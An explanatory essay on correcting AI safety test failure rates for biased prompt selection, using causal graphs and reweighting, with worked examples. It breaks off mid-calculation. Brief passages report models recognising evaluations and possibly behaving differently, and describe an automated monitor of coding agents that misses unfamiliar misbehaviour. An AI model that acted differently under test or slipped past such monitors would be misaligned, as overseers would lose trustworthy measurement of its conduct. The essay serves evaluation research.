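# Correcting AI Evaluation Results for Non-Random Selection of Test Inputs

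## The gap between test failure rates and harm in deployment

Before a company releases an AI language model, it usually runs the model on a set of test prompts and counts how many responses break a safety rule. Testers often choose these prompts because they are difficult, involve a severe danger or made an earlier model fail, so the failure rate on the test is a poor guide to how often the released model will respond badly to its users. Pollsters who rely on volunteers and doctors who run trials on selected patients face the same problem, and statisticians have developed methods to apply results from a selected sample to the population of interest. The methods described here start from a causal graph, a diagram of which features of a prompt affect the model's response and which affect the prompt's chance of being included in the test.

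### Two different rates

The test sample is the set of inputs on which evaluators ran and graded the model. An input is a prompt together with any conversation before it. The indicator S equals 1 for inputs in the test sample. The harm indicator Y equals 1 if the model's response is harmful under a fixed grading rule, and 0 otherwise. The test failure rate is E[Y | S=1], the average of Y over the test sample.

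A forecast requires the deployment harm rate E\*[Y], which is the average of Y over the deployment distribution P\*. P\* is the mix of inputs the model will receive in real use. The deployment harm rate can differ greatly from the test failure rate, even though both are averages for the same model under the same grading rule.

A hypothetical test has 20,000 prompts of three types. Everyday prompts are ordinary requests, borderline prompts touch on sensitive subjects, and adversarial prompts are open attempts to extract something harmful.

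| Request type | Test prompts | Failures | Failure rate | Share of deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 4,000 | 4 | 0.1% | 97% |
| Borderline | 6,000 | 120 | 2% | 2.9% |
| Overtly adversarial | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% | 0.1% |

The model failed on 2,124 of the 20,000 prompts, so the raw test rate is 10.62%. Averaging the three failure rates by their share of deployment gives

0.97 × 0.1% + 0.029 × 2% + 0.001 × 20% = 0.175%,

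which is about 61 times lower. The source of the failures changes too. Adversarial prompts produced 94% of the failures in the test, yet they account for only about 11% of the deployment figure, and everyday requests account for more than half of it.

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, trace this sort of averaging to a century of "standardization" in demography. They give the example of applying the results of a medical trial in Los Angeles to New York, where the population is older, by reweighting the effect in each age group by New York's age distribution. They point out that this calculation doesn't explain why the age-specific effects should be the same in both cities.

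The figure of 0.175% is right only if evaluators chose the prompts within each type without regard to anything else that affects failure. Suppose the everyday prompts were all short, single questions, while real everyday conversations are long and the model fails on 0.5% of them. The deployment harm rate would then be 0.563%, more than three times as high, and readers couldn't detect the difference from the table.

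### Graded harm and harm in the world

Y is the output of a grader, usually another language model that follows written instructions, and it depends heavily on which grader is used. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, separated five published safety tests into prompts and graders. They collected responses from 13 open models to every prompt set, then scored the same responses with all five graders. On the ForbiddenQuestions prompts, that test's own grader marked 97% of responses unsafe. The JailbreakBench grader, whose rule requires specific harmful detail, marked about 12% of the same responses unsafe, and the other three graders marked between 29% and 45%. A deployment harm rate therefore has no definite value until the grading rule is specified, and a forecast can only be compared with a later measurement that uses the same rule.

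Even a perfect grader would record failures, which may not lead to injury. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed framework for deciding whether to deploy AI systems, expresses the expected loss from failures as a product of three terms: the probability of a failure, the probability that the failure leads to harm after the system's safeguards have acted, and the expected severity of that harm. The framework as a whole has not been empirically validated, but the product follows from the chain rule of probability. A response that recommends a dangerous dose of a drug hurts nobody if a filter stops it or if the reader checks with a pharmacist first. Harm can also occur without a failure, for instance when a fraudster uses an acceptable letter. The deployment harm rate concerns only the first of the three terms. The other two depend on who sees the response, whether they act on it and what happens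 when they do.

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) measured both how often a model used manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, and how much it influenced people. They had 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India either talk with Google's Gemini 3 Pro or read static cards, then recorded whether participants changed their minds or committed money. In the public policy conversations, a model told to manipulate used manipulative cues in 30.3% of its responses, compared with 8.8% for a model given only a covert goal. Both versions influenced people more than the cards did on most measures, but the researchers found no significant difference between the two versions. In the finance experiments, the version told to manipulate did strengthen beliefs more often, so the rate of graded cues can be informative,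 but it is a weak proxy for the effect on people.

Severity also varies with the reader. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked a language-model judge to rate health and financial advice on a seven-point safety scale, first without information about the user and then with a user profile. For highly vulnerable users, adding the profile lowered the rating of identical responses from 5 to 3. The researchers did not validate their judge against human experts, and they trusted the direction of the change more than its size. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes measuring "harmful capability uplift", the increase in a person's capacity to cause harm when a model assists them, which requires experiments with people. Such experiments are expensive, whereas grading is cheap enough to repeat on thousands of prompts before release and on real traffic afterwards,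 so the corrections use Y.

### Reading a causal graph

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable directly influences another. An arrow from request type to Y means that the type of request affects the chance of a harmful response. A path is any route along the arrows, whichever way they point. Two variables can be associated only if a path connects them.

The simplest path is a chain: user's purpose → wording of the prompt → Y. If the model receives only text, the purpose can affect the response only through the wording. Holding the wording fixed then blocks the path, so knowing the purpose doesn't help predict Y among prompts with identical wording.

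A second pattern is the common cause, S ← request type → Y. Adversarial requests make up a larger share of the test than of real traffic, and the model fails on them more often. The model therefore fails more often on test inputs than on other inputs, even though selecting a prompt has no effect on the model. Comparing prompts only with others of the same type, as the averaging in the running example does, blocks this path too.

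A collider on a path is a variable with two arrows pointing into it, such as S in severe topic → S ← jailbreak wording (a jailbreak is wording designed to get past a model's refusals). By contrast, a collider blocks the path when it isn't held fixed. Holding it fixed opens the path and creates an association between its causes. In Pearl and Bareinboim's example, two independent coin flips become dependent once a witness reports that at least one coin landed tails.

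The effect can be large with prompts. Suppose a pool of 10,000 candidate prompts has 1,000 that concern a severe topic and 1,000 that use a jailbreak, with 100 doing both, so the two features are unrelated. The model fails on 20% of jailbreaks and 2% of other prompts, regardless of topic. In the pool, severe and ordinary topics both have a failure rate of 3.8%. Suppose the test's author then keeps only the prompts with at least one of the two features. The test contains all 1,000 severe prompts, which still fail at 3.8%, and 900 prompts on ordinary topics, which are all jailbreaks and fail at 20%. A reader of the results would conclude that the model is about five times safer on severe topics, even though topic has no effect. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* describes the same pattern in epidemiology, where a sample restricted to hospital patients can show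 a negative association between risk factors that are unrelated in the general population.

An analyst who sees only test results is necessarily holding S fixed, because every graded prompt has S=1. This opens any path that collides at S, and the analyst can block that path only by also holding fixed another variable on it, in this case the jailbreak wording.

The general rule is called d-separation. Holding a set of variables fixed blocks a path if the path contains a non-collider in the set, or a collider that is outside the set and has no descendants in it. A variable's descendants are all the variables that can be reached from it by following the arrows. If the set blocks every path between two variables, they are independent once the set is held fixed. Descendants matter in the common case where a reviewer flags prompts for severity or trick wording, and flagged prompts then enter the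 test. The flag is the collider and S is its descendant, so fixing S also opens the path.

Two special nodes connect this machinery to the problem of generalising from a test. Correa, Tian and Bareinboim (2019), in *Adjustment Criteria for Generalizing Experimental Findings*, draw a selection node S that equals 1 when a unit is in the sample, with an arrow into it from every variable that affects inclusion. They also draw square difference nodes, T, each pointing at a variable whose distribution or mechanism may differ between the study and the setting of interest. A causal graph with difference nodes added is a selection diagram. (Pearl and Bareinboim use the letter S for the squares, which invites confusion when reading the two papers together.)

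Correa and colleagues use a drug warning to show why both nodes are needed. Trials for the US Food and Drug Administration found about twice as much suicidal thinking and behaviour among young people on antidepressants as in control groups, and the agency put a strict warning on the label. Reports then suggested that prescriptions had fallen and suicidal events had risen. One possible explanation for the discrepancy is that the trials had excluded young people at high baseline risk, which the diagram would represent with an arrow from baseline risk into S. Another is that the trial population differed from ordinary patients in ethnicity, race and income, which it would represent with a T node pointing to those background factors.

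In the running example, an arrow runs from request type to S. A T node would point at request type if evaluators had picked their prompts from last year's traffic and the mix of requests had since changed. Reweighting the test results by each request type's current share of deployment traffic corrects for both the selection and the change in mix. A T node pointing directly at Y means that an identical prompt has a different chance of a harmful response in deployment than in the test, perhaps because the product gives the model a search tool that the test lacked. Reweighting by request type can't correct for that difference. It gives the right answer when holding request type fixed blocks every path from S and from T to Y, and the case for that condition rests mostly on the assumption that the arrows left out of the diagram don't exist.

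### Why a larger test does not help

A test ten times the size, built the same way, would still be half adversarial and give a failure rate of about 10.62%. Its random error would shrink from roughly 0.4 to 0.14 percentage points, but the estimate would still be centered on the wrong value. More prompts would make the estimate for each prompt type more precise, which is useful when the everyday rate is based on four failures, but they would not correct for how the prompts were selected. Correa and colleagues note that estimates stay biased "regardless of the number of samples collected".

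Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error of a sample average:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

Here f is the fraction of the population that the sample contains, σ is the standard deviation of the measured quantity across the population, and ρ is the correlation, across the population, between a unit's value and its presence in the sample. Random sampling keeps ρ close to zero, and closer as the population grows, but other kinds of selection don't guarantee this. In a survey before the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated ρ at about −0.005 for people reporting a vote for Donald Trump. That correlation made about 2.3 million responses only as accurate as a simple random sample of about 400. Meng warned that more data can make people more confident in a wrong estimate.

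If the 20,000 test prompts all came from 100 million deployment inputs, then f is 0.0002, σ is about 0.042, and the gap between 10.62% and 0.175% corresponds to a ρ of only about 0.035, a correlation many analysts would dismiss. For a given ρ and sample size, the error grows roughly with the square root of the population, so it is larger for a heavily used model than for a niche one. Meng's formula also assumes that the recorded values are correct, which for Y depends on the grader's accuracy.

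### What release decisions rest on

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies and governments rely partly on benchmarks and model evaluations for highly consequential decisions about releasing models. OpenAI, for example, states in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) that it uses a "Challenging Prompts" set for launch decisions and for the system cards it publishes with new models. The accompanying paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, explains that this set consists of real user prompts that had previously induced misbehaviour.

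OpenAI names three weaknesses of ordinary pre-release tests. The first is coverage. A test may contain no prompts of some kind that occurs in deployment, which leaves no failure rate to reweight. The second is selection. Williams and colleagues describe the usual prompts as a "deliberately distorted slice" of possible inputs. On the graph, this means that arrows run into S from features that also affect Y. Reweighting can address this weakness. The third is that models can often recognise a test and may behave differently when they do, which the graph represents with an arrow from a T node to Y. When OpenAI asked its GPT-5.2 model to classify conversations, the model labelled 5.4% of real traffic as evaluation-like, compared with nearly 100% of traditional tests such as the coding benchmark SWE-Bench. OpenAI adds that many of its own tests draw on real traffic and avoid the third problem.

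Selection can inflate one model's failure rate, and it can also reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose a successor to the model in the running example fails on 1,000 adversarial prompts instead of 2,000, on the same 120 borderline prompts, and on 12 everyday prompts instead of 4. Its raw test rate falls from 10.62% to 5.66%, which looks like a large improvement, but its averaged rate rises from 0.175% to 0.359%. If the eight additional everyday failures are not due to chance, a company that relied on the raw rate would release a model that produces harmful responses about twice as often as the one it replaces.

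The raw failure rate is still useful because hard prompts expose failures too rare to appear in a sample of ordinary traffic. OpenAI's alternative, deployment simulation, takes real past conversations and regenerates the next response with the unreleased model. OpenAI does not expect this method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of one million, and if it is severe enough, developers will want to test for it directly.

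## How prompts come to be in a test set

A prompt belongs to the test sample only if someone wrote or collected it, kept it, ran the model on it and graded the response. The choices people make at each stage add arrows to the causal graph. An arrow into S distorts the failure rate when its source is also connected to Y. Analysts have the best chance of correcting the distortion when someone recorded the source, or at least a variable that lies between the source and S.

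### Choosing by topic and severity

Test designers commonly list dangerous topics and collect prompts for each one. Topic is a covariate Z, and selecting prompts by topic adds an arrow from Z to S. Models fail more often on some topics than on others, which completes the path S ← Z → Y. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) tested only risks their designers had defined in advance, with fixed triggers such as a set list of jailbreaks.

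Designers often give every topic the same quota. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, describes a Chinese-language subset of SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety test, that has exactly 300 questions in each of seven categories. Its makers also removed questions containing highly sensitive keywords, partly so that commercial model providers' filters would let the rest through. That rule adds an arrow from wording to S and makes the most sensitive questions less likely to be in the test. Topics are not equally common in real traffic. Yu and colleagues cite figures from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, in which self-harm accounts for about 0.05% of queries and hateful or toxic content for about 0.14%. Equal quotas give these two topics the same weight, although the second is nearly three times as common.

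Authors usually label each prompt with its topic, but they record severity much less often. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those justified the levels using earlier research, industry standards or usage policies. If an author intuitively picked the most alarming prompts within each topic, severity would affect selection (S) but be missing from the data. Reweighting by topic would not correct for this.

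### Keeping prompts that earlier models failed

A test that every model passes cannot show which model is safer. OpenAI wrote in its system card for GPT-5 that its recent models were close to perfect on an older set of disallowed requests, and that it would soon stop publishing results on that set in favour of a harder one. Test builders often make a set harder by running candidate prompts through existing models and keeping the ones the models handle badly. For *ARCH-B* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, researchers generated 2,200 candidate questions and put them to four models. The 1,013 questions that no more than two of them answered correctly went to the main pool for manual review.

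U is a prompt's hidden difficulty, meaning whatever makes models fail on it other than its recorded features, and F equals 1 if the earlier model failed on the prompt. Adding the arrows U → F → S and U → Y to the graph creates a path from S back through F to U and then to Y.

In a hypothetical pool of 100,000 prompts of the same request type, 1% are hard. An earlier model fails on 30% of the hard prompts and 0.1% of the rest. The test builder keeps the 399 prompts on which it failed, 300 of which are hard. A new model with the same failure rates on hard and easy prompts would then fail on about 90 of the 399, or 22.6%. Its failure rate across the whole pool is 0.4%, so the test overstates it by a factor of about 57. Reweighting by request type would not correct this, because every prompt has the same type. The new model would also appear safer than the earlier one, which failed on all 399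 prompts by construction, even though both have the same failure rates across the pool.

OpenAI built its Challenging Prompts set in this way, and warns in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) that error rates on the set "are not representative of average production traffic". GPT-5.5 gave an unsafe response to 17.8% of the harassment prompts in the set. On conversations broadly representative of real use, OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of turns would potentially violate its harassment policy. The second figure covers turns on every subject, so much of the 300-fold difference must come from how rarely harassment arises. In September 2026 OpenAI again used results on challenging requests, drawn from production and from human red-teamers (people who try to provoke failures), to support its claim that GPT-6 Astra is safer than its predecessor.

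The mix of prompts also depends on which models did the screening. In *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025), researchers rewrote questions over up to 20 rounds, aiming to save 50 questions per target model that drew out bias. GPT-4.1 mini showed bias much less often and yielded fewer questions, so the researchers filled some of the gaps, mainly for race, with questions found using a small Qwen model. If researchers then score the same models they used for screening, selection (S) depends directly on the outcome being measured (Y) rather than on an earlier model's failure.

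Screening can also lower the failure rate. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese medical safety test, kept only harmful questions that models from at least two of five families had refused. This would have removed questions that no model recognized as harmful, which may be the ones a new model is most likely to fail.

The builders of a test know F because they ran the earlier model. Others who download the test may receive only the prompts. Nobody has a record of U.

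### Users who opt in or leave feedback

A company may hold only the conversations of users who agreed to share them, so users' decisions can affect which real conversations enter a test. This adds an arrow from the user's characteristics to S, and those characteristics also affect what the user asks. The company can't easily study how the shared conversations differ from the rest, because it doesn't have the conversations of users who declined.

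Feedback creates a harder problem because users react to the response itself. When an analyst uses complaints to estimate the failure rate of the model users complained about, the arrow runs directly from Y to S. When the conversations are instead used to test the next model, the failure users noticed in the earlier model serves as F. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 for factual errors on conversations that users of its earlier models had flagged for such errors, which it called "especially hallucination-prone cases".

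*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) reports that in one commercial deployment, user ratings implied that 34% of responses were satisfactory, while the corrected estimate was 83%. Some types of interaction were more than 28 times as likely to be selected as others.

The two researchers, who work at Cisco, cite these numbers from Gupta and Morandi (2025), *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization*, and did not measure them in their own study. The cited work, which shares an author with their study, is a defensive publication, which puts an invention on the public record so that nobody else can patent it. Its abstract describes the system but gives no figures. The 83% is an estimate of "recovered" quality produced by a correction, and Morandi and Viswanathan state that the defensive publication lacked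 a public, reproducible validation.

Their own experiment gives reason to doubt the filing's method. They took a public dataset in which GPT-4 had scored the responses and counted 62.5% of the responses as good. They then simulated users who were up to ten times as likely to leave feedback when dissatisfied. The raw average of the simulated ratings was 26.2%. The filing's core method, which weights the positive share within each topic by the topic's share of all traffic, gave 36.4%. That estimate was 26 points too low, and its 95% interval missed the true value in all 50 repetitions.

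The method failed because it assumes that satisfied and dissatisfied users respond at the same rate within a topic, which removes the arrow from Y to S. The counts alone are not enough to test this assumption. Suppose 1,000 conversations on one topic bring 20 positive and 40 negative ratings. We would expect these counts if a third of the responses were good and 6% of all users left a rating. We would also expect them if 80% of the responses were good, and 2.5% of satisfied users and 20% of dissatisfied users left a rating. In general, each topic gives two equations for three unknowns: the share of good responses and the two response rates.

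Morandi and Viswanathan added outside assumptions that roughly 7% of satisfied users respond and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to do so. With these loosely held assumptions, the estimate rose to 54.8%, and the 95% interval, from 37.6% to 72.0%, included the true value, as did the intervals in all 50 repetitions. However, 7% is also the midpoint of the range from which the simulation drew its baseline response rates, so the assumption suited the test unusually well. When they simulated users whose satisfaction had no effect on responding, the same model's estimate was off by 12.5 points, while the raw average was off by only 2.5. The direction of the difference between the deployment figures, 34% and 83%, is therefore plausible if unhappy users do respond more, but nobody has verified its size.

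Companies do record who left feedback and whether it was positive. The missing information is what the silent majority thought.

### Items that graders skip

An input is in the test sample only if its response received a grade. Graders may skip a response because it is empty, it breaks off, or software can't extract an answer from it. Human graders usually have time for only a fraction of the responses. In each case the arrow into S comes from a property of the response, and the response also determines Y.

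OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents shows how selection can hide particular kinds of failure. An automated monitor rates transcripts for misbehaviour from 0 to 4, and people mainly review those rated 3 or 4. On 21 real transcripts that staff had labelled severity 3, the monitor gave at least a 3 in 97.6% of its attempts. To imitate unfamiliar misbehaviour, OpenAI then deleted the description of each category from the monitor's instructions. Fewer than half of the severity-3 cases still received a 3, although 95% received at least a 2. Human reviewers would therefore see a smaller share of new kinds of misbehaviour than of familiar ones. The graph for this process has an arrow from familiarity to the monitor's rating and another from the rating to selection (S).

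Analysts also exclude items. Morandi and Viswanathan dropped 9,768 of their 20,000 simulated interactions (49%) because their software could not assign them to a dense enough topic. They argue that sparse topics give unreliable estimates. But the exclusion adds an arrow from the rarity of a request to S, and unusual requests may well have a different failure rate.

Evaluators can easily count missing grades and often know why they are missing, but they don't know the value of Y for those items.

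### Scoring only correct answers

Sometimes researchers have usable outputs for every prompt but choose to score only some of them. This happens in studies of chain-of-thought faithfulness, which test whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, examined 18 papers and found several rules for choosing outputs. For example, one analysis of mathematics competition problems checked only correct responses for shortcuts. Safety evaluators make a similar choice when they rate the harmfulness only of responses that weren't refusals, or only of agent runs that finished the task.

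Pan and Pan measured the effect of keeping only the tasks that a model first answered correctly. They gave models multi-step arithmetic tasks and recorded whether each answer was correct (C=1). They then changed one intermediate value, computed the new correct answer with a program, and recorded whether the model's answer changed to match it (A=1). They used this second outcome, compliance, to measure faithfulness. Because the program supplies a reference answer for every task, they could compare compliance on all tasks with compliance on those first answered correctly.

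The causal model has seven variables: C, A, the difficulty of the task, the model's reliance on its written reasoning, its ability to reach the answer by a shortcut, the correctness of the reasoning, and the random assignment of the change. Restricting the analysis to C=1 matters because difficulty is a common cause of correctness and compliance, with harder tasks lowering both. It also matters because correctness is a collider, since a model can get the right answer either by relying on its reasoning or by using a shortcut.

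The size of the resulting gap follows from the definition of an average:

Δ = E[A | C=1] − E[A] = E[AC]/P(C=1) − E[A] = Cov(A, C)/P(C=1).

This requires no assumptions about the graph. It is Meng's formula from the previous section in another form, where P(C=1) is f, the fraction of items that enter the sample.

| Model | Tasks | Answered correctly | Compliance, all tasks | Compliance, correct only | Gap in points (95% interval) |
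|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 100 | 79.0% | 44.0% | 45.6% | 1.6 (−3.4 to 6.6) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 200 | 66.5% | 55.5% | 57.9% | 2.4 (−2.6 to 7.2) |
| GLM-5.3 | 1,000 | 51.5% | 50.7% | 58.1% | 7.4 (4.3 to 10.4) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 300 | 48.3% | 52.7% | 58.6% | 6.0 (0.2 to 11.8) |

All four gaps are positive, but only the two larger ones are statistically significant on their own. Pan and Pan pooled the runs using a test that compares tasks only within the same model. The pooled odds ratio was 1.70, so the odds of compliance were 70% higher on tasks the model had first answered correctly. The GLM-5.3 run contributes most of this evidence. Without it, the association is weaker but still significant (p = 0.025). Pan and Pan counted unreadable answers as non-compliant. Treating them as missing shrank all four gaps, but each remained positive.

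Pan and Pan tried to explain the gap using a recorded proxy for difficulty, the number of steps in a task that they could edit. In the GLM-5.3 run, accuracy fell from 75% on tasks with one such step to 30% on tasks with eleven. Differences between tasks with different numbers of editable steps accounted for 42.8% of the gap, but reweighting by the number of steps removed only 23% to 34% of it. The detector found no shortcut use in these runs, so they don't support the shortcut explanation, although the detector can miss shortcuts that a model doesn't acknowledge. All the evidence comes from arithmetic, so the size of the gap may not carry over to safety tests.

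Researchers who select on correctness always know C, and they usually have the outputs they left out. Pan and Pan recommend scoring every output that has a reference answer, which removes this arrow.

### Test formats that change behaviour

The format of a test can change the response to a prompt without affecting which prompts are in the test. This adds an arrow from a difference node T to Y but no arrow into S.

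Most benchmarks differ from ordinary use. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, while 40.7% used at least some constructed tasks, such as questions about fictional conversations. The review also found that 21.1% required structured output such as JSON, a data format that can itself cause errors. A multiple-choice safety question tests whether a model can pick out the safe answer, but the model may write something different when a user asks for help.

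Prompt wording affects results too. Pan and Pan's detector found shortcut use in none of GLM-5.3's responses to neutrally worded prompts and in 10% of its responses to prompts meant to encourage it. A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures should be read alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

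Developers can weaken this arrow by making tests more realistic. To replay internal coding sessions with GPT-5.5, OpenAI built a simulator that imitates the responses of outside tools. Another model, asked to tell the original session from the simulated one, chose correctly 52.5% of the time, barely better than chance.

Evaluators generally know the format of their own test, but they cannot measure its effect from the test results because every prompt has the same format.

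### How common and how large the mismatch is

Bean and colleagues found that only 17.1% of 445 benchmarks used random sampling for any of their items, and 7.0% used it exclusively. Even the designers who sampled at random drew from a set of tasks they had defined themselves, which need not resemble deployment. Many others used convenience sampling, which means taking whatever data is easily available. The paper gives their share as 27.0% in its recommendations, but its results section reports that 12.3% used convenience sampling exclusively and "another 27.0%" used it in part, which would total about 39%. One example is a benchmark that reuses questions from a mathematics exam taken without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with, so the results don't predict how a model handles larger ones.

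The review covers benchmarks of all kinds, only 8.1% of which concern alignment. It also leaves out the tests that companies build for their own use. So it is good evidence that non-random selection is normal in published benchmarks, but weaker evidence about the tests used in release decisions.

Kaur measured how much safety prompts differ from real user messages. She compared AdvBench (520 prompts) and HarmBench (400 prompts), two widely used collections of harmful requests, with 9,089 opening messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a dataset of real conversations with chatbots. On a similarity score based on the words in each prompt, the benchmark prompts scored about 0.18 against one another and 0.057 against the real messages. A second score, based on a neural network's representation of meaning, gave 0.19 and 0.055.

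These figures show that the benchmarks occupy a narrow region, but they indicate only roughly how large the mismatch is. Real queries cover every subject, so two picked at random would probably also score low against each other, and Kaur gives no such figure for comparison. All three datasets date from 2023 or 2024, before current models and many of their current uses. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a commercial security-testing business with an interest in how companies test AI systems. She notes that the LMSYS sample represents ordinary use, so the result does not show how close the benchmarks are to real attacks. A collection of harmful requests could differ greatly from everyday traffic and still resemble what attackers send, as its designers intend. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare the benchmarks with.

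A similarity score can't be converted into an error in the failure rate. Kaur points out more generally that a test with no failures puts no upper limit on the rate of harm in deployment unless some assumption links the test and deployment distributions, because all of the harm could come from inputs that the test almost never includes.

### One graph for a typical safety test

Suppose a developer combines prompts written for a list of severe topics with real conversations in which its previous model failed, including some that users reported. It runs the new model on all of them in a test environment, and an automated grader skips responses that it can't read. The graph has these arrows:

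- Topic → S, because the developer chose the list, and topic → Y.
- Hidden difficulty → earlier failure → S, and hidden difficulty → Y.
- Earlier failure → user report → S, with a further arrow into the report from the user's readiness to complain.
- Topic and hidden difficulty → readable response → S.
- T → Y, for the differences between the test environment and the real product.

The developer's logs contain the topic, the earlier failure, the user report and whether the response was readable. They do not contain hidden difficulty, but every path from hidden difficulty to S passes through something in the logs, so it may be possible to correct for selection without measuring difficulty. If a tester had also added prompts because they looked tricky, hidden difficulty would have its own arrow into S, and the logs would no longer cover every path.

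S is also a collider between topic and hidden difficulty, so the severe topics would look safer than they are, as in the earlier jailbreak example. The real conversations in the test set are all ones the earlier model failed on, so they provide no evidence about the conversations it handled well, which make up nearly all of real traffic.

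## Which variables must be adjusted for

An analyst who wants to correct a test failure rate often has more covariates than the correction needs. Leaving out an important covariate keeps the bias, and adding the wrong one can create new bias. Correa and colleagues proved a rule for using the graph to determine which sets of covariates give the correct deployment failure rate. They wrote it for experiments such as drug trials, but it applies to AI evaluations because they are also experiments.

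### Why an evaluation is an experiment

Let X be the model that answers a prompt and Y be whether the response is harmful. When users choose among a product's models, a trait such as expertise may affect both X and Y. The confounding path X ← expertise → Y then links the model to the outcome even if all the models are equally safe, so a difference in two models' failure rates would partly reflect differences between their users.

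The standard remedy is Judea Pearl's backdoor criterion. A set of covariates Z satisfies it if Z contains no descendant of X and blocks every path between X and Y that has an arrow into X. The analyst can then compute

Pₓ(y) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z),

which takes the failure rate at each value of Z and weights it by how common that value is. Pₓ(y) is the distribution of Y when somebody sets the model to x, whereas P(y | x) describes the cases in which the model happened to be x.

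An evaluator who runs model x on every test prompt removes all the arrows into X, so there is no backdoor path to block. Selection into the test (the arrows into S) and differences between the test and the product (the T nodes) can still bias the result. The evaluator wants to recover P\*ₓ(y), the distribution of Y if model x answered every input in the deployment distribution.

### The st-adjustment criterion

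The formula that Correa and colleagues study is

P\*ₓ(y) = Σ_z Pₓ(y | z, S=1) P\*(z).

For the harm indicator, this is the averaging by request type in the running example. The formula is correct if Z satisfies the st-adjustment criterion (s for selection, t for transportability, which means carrying a result over to another setting). The criterion has an outcome condition and a weight condition:

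- Outcome condition: given Z and X, Y is independent of S and of every T node, in the graph without the arrows into X.
- Weight condition: this concerns any covariates in Z that the model affects and that are still associated with Y, given X and the covariates in Z that the model doesn't affect. They must be independent of X, given the rest of Z.

The outcome condition means that inputs with the same values of Z have the same failure rate in the test as in deployment. The weight condition is needed because P\*(z) comes from records of ordinary traffic, which other models answered.

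The proof that the criterion is sufficient uses the two conditions in turn. By the law of total probability, P\*ₓ(y) = Σ_z P\*ₓ(y | z) P\*ₓ(z). The weight condition lets the analyst replace P\*ₓ(z) with the recorded P\*(z) without changing the sum. The outcome condition then lets them replace P\*ₓ(y | z) with the test result Pₓ(y | z, S=1).

If Z contains only covariates that the model does not affect, such as the topic or language of an opening prompt, the weight condition holds automatically and the analyst needs to check only the outcome condition. Correa and colleagues also prove that when T nodes are the only problem, every valid set contains a valid subset of such covariates, so only selection can make it necessary to adjust for variables that the model affects.

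Sometimes no covariates are needed. He, Wang and Li (2025), in *Recover Experimental Data with Selection Bias using Counterfactual Logic*, show that a selected experiment gives the population result directly if no open path connects S to the outcome under the experiment. A test of all the conversations whose random ID ends in 7 would qualify. They also show that adding an arrow to a graph never makes an unrecoverable result recoverable, so an analyst who is unsure whether an arrow exists should draw it.

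The criterion is necessary as well as sufficient. If Z fails it, the formula is wrong for at least one set of probabilities consistent with the graph. Correa and colleagues prove this by constructing such cases. For a path that Z leaves open, they delete every arrow outside the path and choose probabilities for the variables on it. In the running example, the path S ← conversation length → Y is open if evaluators chose only short everyday prompts, so the formula could give 0.175% when the true rate was 0.563%. An invalid set can still give the right answer by luck, for instance if length does not affect failures, but the graph does not guarantee this.

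### The antidepressant example

In the antidepressant trials described earlier, X is the drug and Y is suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Baseline risk (B) affects the outcome, inclusion in the trials, and who takes the drug outside them. Background factors (E), such as income, affect the outcome and who takes the drug, and a T node points to E.

Random assignment removes the arrows from B and E into X, which leaves the paths S ← B → Y and T → E → Y. Adjusting for B alone leaves the path from T open, and adjusting for E alone leaves the path from S open. The set {B, E} blocks both. The drug can't change a patient's background or the risk they had before taking it, so the weight condition holds too, and

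P\*ₓ(y) = Σ_{b,e} Pₓ(y | b, e, S=1) P\*(b, e).

An analyst would compute the rate of suicidal events in the trials for each combination of risk and background, then weight each rate by how common that combination is among all young people with depression.

If the trials excluded every young person with elevated baseline risk, they provide no data for estimating Pₓ(y | high risk, e, S=1), and the formula is missing a term for the patients who matter most. The graph does not show this problem, so the criterion has to be combined with overlap, the requirement that every kind of input found in deployment has some chance of being in the test sample.

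### Topic, hidden difficulty and format

Adjusting for topic is enough when evaluators selected prompts by topic alone, because it blocks the path S ← topic → Y between selection (S) and the outcome (Y), and the model doesn't affect the topic. If severity also influenced selection within each topic, adjusting for topic alone is not enough.

Selection on earlier failures creates the path S ← earlier failure ← hidden difficulty → Y. Topic isn't on this path, so {topic} fails. Adding the earlier failure to the set blocks the path without anyone having to measure difficulty, but overlap then becomes the problem. In the pool of 100,000 prompts from the previous section, the earlier model failed on 399 prompts, and the new model fails on 22.6% of those. It also fails on 0.31% of the other 99,601. Weighting the two rates gives

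0.4% × 22.6% + 99.6% × 0.31% ≈ 0.4%,

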